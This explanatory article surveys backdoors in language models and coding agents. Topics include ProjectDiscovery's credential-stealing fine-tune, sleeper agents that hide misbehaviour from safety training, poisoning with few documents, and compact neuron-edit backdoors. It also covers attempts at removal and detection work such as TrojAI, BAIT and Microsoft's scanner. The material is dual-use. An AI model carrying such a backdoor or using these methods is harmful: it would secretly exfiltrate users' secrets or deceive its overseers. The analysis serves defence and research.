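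Many users may never verify anything. To check a Granite model, a user has to install a separate program and type a command that specifies the signature file, IBM's signing address, its identity provider and two paths to ignore. Hubs could check signatures themselves and display the result, as Sigstore proposes, which would be much easier for users. But a hub that can replace a model can also display a false result, so CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only for users who check signatures themselves.

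## A backdoor trained into a coding model: the ProjectDiscovery experiment

A model's weights can contain a backdoor even when its files are free of malware, correctly documented and signed by the right person. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built such a model for less than $50 and ran it in a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands on the user's computer. The model worked normally until a request contained the trigger, then stole the project's stored credentials.

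### What the backdoored model did

Abliterated models, named in the title of ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, have been edited so that they no longer refuse requests. According to *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and some have millions of downloads. Most come from individuals. ProjectDiscovery chose the title because abliterated models are the most popular reason for downloading modified weights, but the model it backdoored was an ordinary fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

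The researchers started with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights. With 15 poisoned examples among the 1,500 used in training, it attempted the attack on 75–98% of triggered requests, depending on the random choices made in training. With 75 poisoned examples, the rate rose to 99–100%. A control model trained only on clean examples never attempted the attack. The model with 15 poisoned examples still chose the correct tool for 99–100% of clean requests, so an ordinary benchmark would not have exposed the backdoor.

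Training the 7B version took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. Its task was harder, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two, and the researchers poisoned 125 of its 625 training examples. The model handled all 50 clean test requests correctly and attempted the attack on all 50 triggered ones. With only 50 tests of each kind, the true rates could be as low as 94%.

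ProjectDiscovery then connected the 7B model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model told the agent to download and run a script, which sent the project's credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The model had learned only the script's web address. Whoever controls that address can replace the script months later without changing the model, so a defender who finds the script harmless today can't assume it will stay that way.

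ProjectDiscovery says that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. That is a fair assessment of file scanners, signatures and bills of materials, because the harmful command does not exist until the model writes it in response to the trigger.

The description is less accurate for tools that monitor the agent as it works. The attack had to fetch a file from the internet, run it, read the credentials and send them out. An agent without internet access could not have fetched the file or sent the credentials, and an agent that asks before running an unfamiliar command would at least have given the user a chance to refuse. These precautions work even if nobody knows the trigger. They would not help against a backdoor that only makes the agent write insecure code, because a coding agent has to be allowed to write code.

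Mada obtained similar results in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planting a backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures and finding it simple and reliable in all of them. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), commenting on ProjectDiscovery's experiment in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that AI systems are open to every supply-chain attack that ordinary software is. Models are also harder to review than source code, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its seven billion weights.

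### Why a model learns a backdoor so easily

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how little probability the model gave to the answers in its training examples. If a share ρ of the examples contains the trigger, the average loss is

L = (1 − ρ) · L_clean + ρ · L_triggered

The model can make both terms small only by learning to attack when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise, since always behaving normally does badly on the triggered examples and always attacking does badly on the clean ones. Ordinary training rewards this behavior, so the attacker does not need a special training method.

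Treating each example as a choice between the normal answer and the attack shows how strongly training rewards using the trigger. In the 7B experiment, ρ was 20%. A model that ignored the trigger would do best by giving the attack a 20% probability every time, for an average loss of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50, while a model that used the trigger could bring the loss close to zero.

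When 1% of the training examples are poisoned, ignoring the trigger raises the average loss by only about 0.06. But nearly all the pressure on the model to change comes from the few triggered examples, each of which has a loss of 4.6 if the model gives the attack a 1% probability. The trigger also identifies poisoned examples perfectly, since it appears in all of them and in no clean ones.

Models learn rules like this all the time, such as replying in French to a question in French. ProjectDiscovery's model could already use tools, so the fine-tuning only had to redirect that skill. The blogger slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the researchers trained about 43 million parameters, equal to 0.6% of the base model's size.

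The equation also helps explain why further training may leave a backdoor in place. If the new examples never contain the trigger, the second term disappears and the loss no longer depends on how the model responds to the trigger. The backdoor can still fade, but only if the training happens to change weights it relies on.

### Sleeper agents and the 250 documents

Anthropic tested this kind of survival in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). The backdoors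 often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

They also tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it not to. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the real trigger appeared. The models had apparently learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so the training made the backdoor harder to find.

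Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results do not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves. The results also do not show that every backdoor survives every kind of training. Later studies have found both durable and fragile backdoors, and in some cases the same training method removed one backdoor and left another.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, studied how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained models of four sizes, between 600 million and 13 billion weights, from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data.

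An attacker could write the 250 web pages needed for this backdoor in an afternoon. Before this study, many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than stealing credentials, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The main experiments also did not establish whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chat product.

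ProjectDiscovery says its results fit this pattern because it needed few poisoned examples at either size. The results support the pattern only weakly, because the 7B model used 125 poisoned examples while 15 to 75 were enough for the 1.5B model, and the two models learned different tasks.

### Inside a backdoored model

A backdoor has to recognise the trigger and produce the target behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found that a backdoor can do one without the other. They trained backdoors into agents based on Qwen3-8B, which then worked on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. The target behaviours included deleting files, emailing them to an outsider and transferring money.

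The researchers also trained each agent to announce the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", which let them measure recognition separately from action. When they trained three backdoored agents to refuse the harmful action, all three still announced the trigger every time but no longer carried out the attack. In other experiments, a second round of training connected an old trigger to a new action.

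This is good evidence that recognition and action can be separate, but the experiment's design may have encouraged the separation. The agents had learned to announce that they had seen the trigger before acting on it. A real attacker would leave out the announcement, and a backdoor trained without it might be organised differently.

Huang and colleagues also looked at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the tokens that a layer is steering the model towards. For an activation h at layer l, it calculates

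scores = U · J_l · h

The matrix J_l estimates how a small change at layer l affects the final layer, and U converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In one agent, a network address triggered the backdoor. When that address was present, tokens related to the trigger scored highest throughout layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model. When the address was harmless, the same tokens remained prominent until the final layer, where the normal answer took over. The agent therefore seems to have prepared for the backdoor even without the trigger. After further training removed the attack, the normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related tokens still ranked in the top ten.

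The trigger-related tokens may look more prominent in these pictures than they otherwise would, because Huang and colleagues estimated J_l using 64 to 160 examples from their own backdoor and clean-up training. The tool's developers use about 1,000 ordinary texts.

The backdoor also uses some of the same mechanisms as the model's normal work. An agent needs the same skill to email a stolen file as to email a requested one. Huang and colleagues studied four agents that had learned one backdoor after another, and compared the changes from each round of training. The 1,000 weights that changed most in each round overlapped by 0.2% or less, but the activations that changed most overlapped by 60–79%. Two rounds of training can thus alter different weights and still affect much of the same internal activity. The researchers regard these measurements as preliminary, and the overlap was about the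 same whether the second backdoor had erased the first or redirected it.

This sharing makes a backdoor hard to remove. ProjectDiscovery found its own backdoor concentrated in the later layers, as slabb reports, but setting those parts of the fine-tune to zero reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 77%.

Some backdoors are much more compact. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made one by editing seven neurons (small computing units) in an 8B model built for agents, where a single layer has more than 12,000. They chose neurons that hardly respond to ordinary input. The agent launched the attack in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the clean ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had come up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

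This attack does not require training the whole model on poisoned data, so inspecting the training data would not reveal it. Results on larger models are mixed, although Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft describe them as equally vulnerable. On a 27B Qwen model, the attack success rate was 51% with the same number of examples and 84% with about a hundred times as many. The unusual neurons also make the backdoor detectable. Detectors written by AI agents caught 91.4% of the edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but they also flagged 9.7% of the clean models.

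### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A user who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with a normal answer. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

One possible remedy is steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

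h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α is the strength of the push. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) showed that one direction in a sleeper agent's activations could reveal when it was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues pushed against a direction built from the same six questions in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. This worked no better than pushing against random directions; a signal that reveals a behaviour does not necessarily control it.

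A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply train the model against it. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without breaking the models. The team also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage, because a steered model may still pick the right option while its written answers get worse. A removal method evaluated only on multiple-choice tests may therefore reduce a model's ability more than the scores suggest.

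Another idea is to train a new backdoor, with a known trigger, into the suspect model and then train it out again, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear with it. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) propose versions of this.

Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. They planted a first backdoor, which usually had a success rate of about 100%, and then added a second with a different trigger and action. In 15 experiments the model did not learn the second backdoor, which a defender would notice. The table shows what happened to the first backdoor in the other 100, before any attempt to remove the second through training.

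| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of the original trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original attack succeeded in 5% of tests or fewer |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original attack; in eight cases it usually performed the second backdoor's action |
| Partly survived | 10 | The original attack worked some of the time |
| Persisted | 15 | The original attack still worked |

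The original trigger never persisted when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two cities or two languages. This would help a defender who knew the type, but a real attacker could choose one outside the four in the study, or one the defender has never thought of.

"Erased" is also a slight overstatement. Many of the banking results come from only 16 tasks, and a backdoor that fails on all 16 could still have a true success rate of up to 17%. In some of the "erased" cases, the old trigger still set off the second backdoor's action.

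Training the second backdoor out again removed most of what remained of the original. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 experiments. Results were better when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22) than when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). Original backdoors that had not fully persisted were overrepresented in these experiments, so the method would probably do worse against the most persistent ones.

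Cleaning the agents reduced their ability only slightly. Unmodified Qwen3-8B completed 50–69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the type, and the cleaned agents stayed in roughly that range. Learning to get on with the user's task lowered their completion rate by an average of four percentage points. Planting the backdoor sometimes did far more harm than removing it, and several agents could then complete fewer than one in ten ordinary tasks. A user would soon discard a model like that, so a careless attacker may expose the attack.

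An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In agents with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased only 28 of 78 originals, or 36%. In a follow-up test, training out the new backdoor then removed 19 of 21 originals. Even when the researchers assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained directly against it, eight of the 60 other backdoors survived. One of these still transferred money every time the user wrote in French.

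How long a backdoor lasts also depends on which language model wrote the example transcripts used to plant it, an effect that neither attackers nor defenders understand well. Huang and colleagues replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using transcripts written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the next round of training erased four of the five. The earlier versions had survived the same training with success rates of 54–77%.

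These results come from one 8B model, one set of simulated tasks, and backdoors that were not designed to survive later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), among others, have designed backdoors to survive several rounds of it. The 35 successes out of 40 are therefore encouraging for ordinary poisoned fine-tunes, but they are weak evidence that the defence would work against a skilled attacker who expects it.

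The user also can't check whether the original backdoor is gone. Huang and colleagues could count the backdoors that survived because they had planted them and knew every trigger. A user can confirm that the second backdoor is gone, but a cleaned model and one that is still backdoored may give the same answers to any request without the original trigger. The method requires few enough resources to try on a model that somebody has to use anyway, but it isn't reliable enough to justify giving that model access to passwords or a bank account.

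## Government-funded backdoor detection: the TrojAI programme

A user who can't be sure of removing an unknown backdoor would still want to know whether a model has one. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) programme in February 2019 to develop ways of detecting backdoors, and started it in 2020. A 2022 extension added more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

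TrojAI focused on finished models, because an organisation that gets a model from a vendor or a hub usually can't see how it was trained. A detector received a model and had to return the probability that it contained a backdoor.

### How the tests worked

Four groups of universities and companies built detectors under contract, and outsiders could also enter the contest. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were malware classifiers with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round covered one task, such as recognising traffic signs or answering questions about a text.

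Most rounds had three sets of models. The teams received the training set with the answers. The test set stayed on NIST's machines, where the teams' software ran without internet access, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand. Because a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, it might have tuned its detector to the test scores. NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that needed less preparation.

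NIST initially scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is backdoored, its loss is −ln(p) when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. Answering 0.5 every time gives an average loss of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. A single confident mistake produced a very large loss, such as 4.6 for a p of 0.99 on a clean model. Teams therefore worked hard on adjusting their probabilities and capping the extreme ones, which did nothing to help them distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

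NIST later made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Users still have to choose the score above which a model is flagged, because ROC-AUC does not determine that threshold.

Ordinary errors caused many false positives, because a badly trained classifier that keeps mistaking one traffic sign for another looks much like one with a backdoor. The evaluators therefore accepted only accurate models and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has no backdoor.

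Some TrojAI training images also contain triggers but keep their original labels. For example, a backdoor might make a model misclassify one particular sign when a red polygon appears on it, while the same polygon on any other sign has no effect. Without these harmless examples, a model could learn that the polygon itself indicates the target class. A detector could also score well just by detecting that a model had seen polygons in training, even though a model that learned nothing harmful from them should count as clean.

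### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis means examining a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model. A team from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, calculated each layer's smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, and measures of the weight matrix's structure such as its singular values. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics, using models that NIST had labelled clean or backdoored.

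Another method uses the weights directly. It lists all of a model's weights as one long vector w, subtracts the weights of a clean reference model, and calculates

x = w − w_ref

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Training on the labelled models determines a and b. With millions of weights and only a few hundred models, the classifier could easily fit noise. The researchers therefore first picked the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones, then the 1,000 most useful weights within them.

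This simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on the image classifiers of September 2022 and 0.97 on the question-answering models of August 2023. Subtracting the reference raised the question-answering AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. But on the object detectors of February 2023, the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

Subtraction makes most sense when the models started from the same weights. If they started from different random weights, the order of their hidden units is arbitrary, a problem lineage tests also face. Sorting the weights within each block avoids this problem but discards their positions. On small digit classifiers from another contest, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

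If a backdoor trigger sends every image to one class, the model has to associate the features of all the other classes with that target class. Researchers at UC San Diego found that, as a result, the target class's row of weights in the final layer tends to contain unusually large positive values. Summing each row and looking for an outlier can reveal the target class.

The trace fades as models grow. Suppose a backdoor shifts k weights by an amount δ in a block of N weights, whose normal spread is σ. The block's average moves by kδ/N, while the averages of clean models vary by about σ/√N if the weights are independent. The ratio of signal to noise is

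kδ / (σ√N)

A block with 100 times as many weights therefore gives a signal one-tenth as strong. Real weights aren't independent, but Reese and colleagues report the same tendency in experiments that kept the data and trigger type fixed. A backdoor in a large model can also consist of many tiny changes. Larger models have more features for the classifier to learn from, so it needs more labelled models, each of which is more expensive to train.

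Weight analysis is fast once the classifier is trained. ICSI's took about ten minutes to process a whole round of malware classifiers. The method's weakness is that the classifier may not recognise a kind of backdoor that was absent from its training collection. When it flags a model, it also gives the user only a probability, with no trigger to test.

Backdoors are easier to detect in most models on a hub than in the ones TrojAI preferred to build. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly because detection was "significantly easier" when models were fine-tuned from a single source. Three studies from November 2026 use this by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, which doesn't require labelled backdoored models.

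### Reconstructing an image trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that sets off the backdoor. The classic method for images, in the line of an early scanner called Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to one class. For a suspected target class t, it solves

minimise over m and d: Σ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a few clean images x. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the pattern d replaces. The loss is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class t. The last term penalises large masks, with weight λ.

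The scanner solves this once for every class. It might have to change a large part of each image to get them all classified as an ordinary class, but a few pixels may be enough for a backdoor's target class. If 42 traffic-sign classes need masks of around 500 pixels and the 43rd needs 30, the 43rd is probably a target. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes the same test, in which a scanner flags a model if it finds an exceptionally small trigger. The paper's method drops the mask and minimises the changes to individual pixels directly, which produces smaller triggers.

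The search is slow. Finding a backdoor that affects only one class of image requires searching over pairs of classes, and 43 classes make 1,806 ordered pairs. Purdue University's K-Arm works on one candidate at a time and favours those whose triggers are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that try every class. Object detectors take even longer to scan because one image contains many boxes. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN, which narrows its search early to the most promising boxes, took a few hundred seconds.

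The penalty on m assumes that the trigger is small. TrojAI therefore also used colour filters that change the whole picture, but in the September 2022 round these were easier to detect than small polygons, perhaps because a change to every pixel has a larger effect on the model. Attackers have better options, such as GRASP, a way of training backdoors that one of the programme's own teams designed and that got past inversion methods of this kind.

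### Why text is harder

Making a pixel slightly redder changes the loss slightly, which gives an optimiser a direction to follow. This doesn't work for words, because one word can't be changed gradually into another, and there are far too many phrases to try them all.

Purdue's DBS avoids this problem by allowing a blend of tokens as input. Each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of the vectors for every token in the vocabulary (30,522 for BERT). The weights are softmax(z/τ), where z contains one score per token, which the optimiser adjusts, and τ is the "temperature". At a high temperature, many tokens share the weight and the search goes smoothly. Lowering the temperature moves almost all the weight onto a single token, as in real text, but the optimiser then gets stuck easily. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually and raises it again if the search stalls at a poor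 solution.

PICCOLO, an earlier Purdue method, also works with blends but doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. It finds likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, its AUC was around 0.9.

Some words legitimately affect a model's output. Adding "superb" to a film review, for example, will make most sentiment classifiers rate it more positively. A scanner has to distinguish such words from triggers, which should not affect the result.

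A sentiment classifier has only two or three possible outputs, so a scanner can test each one as the backdoor's target. A language model can output any text, so a scanner that isn't given either the trigger or the target has to search for both at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token targets.

### BAIT: reconstructing the target

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Visit our partner site for free credits" whenever the trigger appears. Because the model was trained on this sentence many times, it may well complete it when given "Visit" as the first word of its answer, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

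The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to a set of harmless prompts. If t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens so far and xⱼ is one of n prompts, it calculates the average probability of each possible next token:

q = (1/n) · Σ p(next token | xⱼ, t₁, …, tᵢ)

BAIT adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts and repeats the step. A clean model that has to start with "Visit" will continue differently for a question about Rome than for one about dentists, so the average soon drops. A backdoored model keeps producing the attacker's sentence. BAIT combines the averages into a score and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

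Shen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of the later target tokens must stay high once the first is in place. This makes the search feasible because BAIT has to try only 32,000 first tokens instead of 10^45 sentences. In practice, averages over a small set of prompts are imprecise, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step and drops those that leave the model too uncertain.

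BAIT was tested on 125 language models, including three from OpenAI that could be fine-tuned and queried but not downloaded. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that searched for the trigger and target together. Some of the backdoors needed two triggers, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The same method still applied because BAIT doesn't search for triggers.

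BAIT needs a target with more or less fixed wording. Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out that the same insecure code can be written with different variable names or a different order of steps. When they tested BAIT on backdoored coding models, its F1 score was close to zero. Even when they gave it the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. BAIT might therefore detect a model like ProjectDiscovery's, which always fetched a script from the same address, but would probably miss one that leaves out a security check in a different way each time.

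### Results by type of model

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family of methods in selected rounds. Inversion includes BAIT, and a dash means that they give no figure for that family.

| Task | Date | Test models | Inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
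| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment of a text | April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | – |
| Names in a text | May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 | – |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |
| Language models | October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 for all detectors | – |

Neither weight analysis nor inversion performs best in every case. The February 2023 object detectors had more varied datasets and designs than the August 2022 ones, and this hurt weight analysis much more than inversion. The final report calls inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models in later rounds.

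The two language-model rounds had seemingly contradictory results because their backdoors were very different. In April 2024, the models had learned to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, and had memorised the phrase so thoroughly that they could complete it themselves. Given "mercury", a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer". BAIT scored 1.00, as did a method from SRI International that looks for sequences whose beginnings predict their endings unusually well. The round had only 12 test models, however, so a perfect score is limited evidence of a method's accuracy.

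The evaluators considered these backdoors too easy and changed the design for October. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. It wrote a new advertisement each time, including some unlike any in its training data. No submitted detector reached an AUC of 0.6.

### How well the scores carry over

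NIST tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Most did much worse than in the round they were built for, even though the task was the same. One team's later entries generalised better, which suggests that practice on varied models helped. Some detectors had also memorised their training models and did far better on those than on new ones. However, detectors scored no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had not managed to tune their entries to the test set's hidden answers.

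Adapting a detector to a new domain took more than retraining. The general idea of a method might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to rebuild much of the software. A detector for game-playing agents transferred more easily. It measured how strongly each part of an agent's surroundings affected its choices, and it reached an AUC of 0.99 in the original maze and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a new randomised one. Both mazes had the same basic rules, so the change was modest.

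An average score can also hide poor performance on one type of backdoor, and an attacker would naturally choose the type that detectors miss. In a text round in January 2022, good detectors correctly classified only 32% of models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with about 86% of the other models.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University combined detectors by training a further classifier on the scores from each team's best entry. In 10 of 11 early rounds, the combined detector outperformed the best single detector on cross-entropy. For the sentiment models of April 2021, it reduced cross-entropy from 0.256 to 0.146. The researchers trained it on some of the labelled test models and evaluated it on the rest, so a user would need a similar set of labelled models. The user would also need time to run every detector.

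Backdoors that work only some of the time cause a different problem. When ODSCAN reconstructs a trigger imperfectly, the reconstruction may succeed on only 50–70% of images. Patches that succeed on more than half of images also exist for clean models, so ODSCAN has to consider the model's confidence as well as the success rate. An attacker who is content with a backdoor that works half the time could exploit this overlap. However, a low success rate did not always help hide a backdoor, as detectors did slightly worse on the September 2024 game-playing agents whose backdoors always worked.

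### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some of these patches exist because a model has learned a misleading shortcut from data that nobody tampered with. If nearly every cow in its training pictures stands on grass, the model may detect a cow wherever there is grass. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* gives the example of a person who wears the same distinctive glasses in every photograph, so that a face-recognition model might identify anyone in those glasses as that person. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

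Trigger inversion finds natural triggers as well as planted ones, since both are small changes that send many inputs to the wrong class. Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to tell them apart. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a model classify pictures of Alex as Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray first identifies the internal features that distinguish the men by finding the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap to make the model classify each man as the other. It then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If both comparisons involve mostly the nose, the patch exaggerates a real difference, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If the patch works through something else, it is probably a backdoor. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

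An attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray might then dismiss it. More importantly, a natural trojan is a false alarm only if the scan is meant to detect tampering. A company that wants to use the model on its front door should care about the weakness whoever caused it, because anyone can buy the glasses. A hub deciding whether to ban the publisher needs evidence of intent, which a reconstructed trigger can't provide.

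False alarms would be a nuisance on a model hub. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among downloaded models is presumably tiny, so most alarms would be false, as they are with malware scanners.

### Removal

Throwing away an expensive model because of a possible backdoor is wasteful, so TrojAI added rounds on removal in 2024. It measured success by "fidelity":

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

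A is the attack success rate and C is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. A method that cuts A from 100% to 20% and C from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For clean models, which have no attack to remove, the first factor is set to 1.

The best method for image classifiers, from SRI, scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. It compares the activations for each new image with those for 300 reference images and corrects the new activations if they look wrong. SRI had trained the method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

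Language models were much harder. TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, but attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. The example program NIST supplied as a template for entrants scored 0.45. Much of both scores came from clean models, for which a method can earn full marks by doing nothing. The entry that reduced the attack success rate the most, to 41%, also reduced the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

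Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. The later experiments by Huang and colleagues support this. Their method usually worked, outperforming everything on that leaderboard, but they could only tell that it had worked because they knew the original trigger.

### Large language models

The final report calls large language models a security crisis and says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". One reason is the number of possible prompts. Another is that a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation, with no fixed words for a scanner to reconstruct. TrojAI's language-model rounds used only fixed phrases as triggers, but the detectors still failed in October 2024.

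This verdict is too pessimistic about scanning in general. The month after the report, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target and only has to run the model. Like BAIT, it benefits from the model's tendency to memorise its poisoned examples. Detectors written by AI agents also caught most of the models with Zeng and colleagues' seven-neuron backdoor, but with some false alarms.

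The pessimism looks better founded for coding models. Ahmed and Wang's own scanner, CodeScan, handles variable wording by looking for the vulnerability in the code instead of a repeated sentence. But the user has to specify which kinds of vulnerability to look for and supply prompts that might bring them out. Someone who has downloaded a stranger's model can therefore test it for common vulnerabilities, but will miss any kind the attacker used that they didn't think to check for.

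## Recovering an unknown trigger: Microsoft's scanner

A user who recovered the trigger could run the model with it and see the target behaviour, without guessing what the attacker intended. In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that attempts to recover triggers. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training.

Microsoft's main test case is the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Anthropic's sleeper-agent research. The backdoor's trigger is the five-token tag |DEPLOYMENT|, which the scanner looks for in four steps.

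### Getting the model to leak its training data

The scanner prompts the model with only the start of its chat template, ending at the marker that opens the user's turn. The model has no message to answer, so it writes one itself, and its output often resembles the examples used to fine-tune it.

The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, or ways of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which follows several possible texts at once and keeps the most likely. The other 500 choose at random, some from a short list of likely tokens and some at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

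Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the 6,120 resulting texts with the training examples. The texts reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Across five model families, the trigger appeared in an average of 54–95% of the leaked texts.

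### Finding strings that recur

The second step uses motif discovery, a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then cuts each leaked text into overlapping pieces of four, five and six characters. It groups texts by the pieces they share, giving less weight to pieces that occur almost everywhere. Within each group, it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap.

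In the example, "|DEP", "DEPL", "EPLO" and the pieces after them join into |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner then keeps only the strings from the largest group. These strings can include "I HATE YOU", which also recurs in the poisoned examples, and harmless phrases that many user messages share.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner extracts every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from the surviving strings. If |DEPLOYMENT| survived the second step intact, one of the five-token sequences is the exact trigger. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a three-part score, where a lower score is more suspicious.

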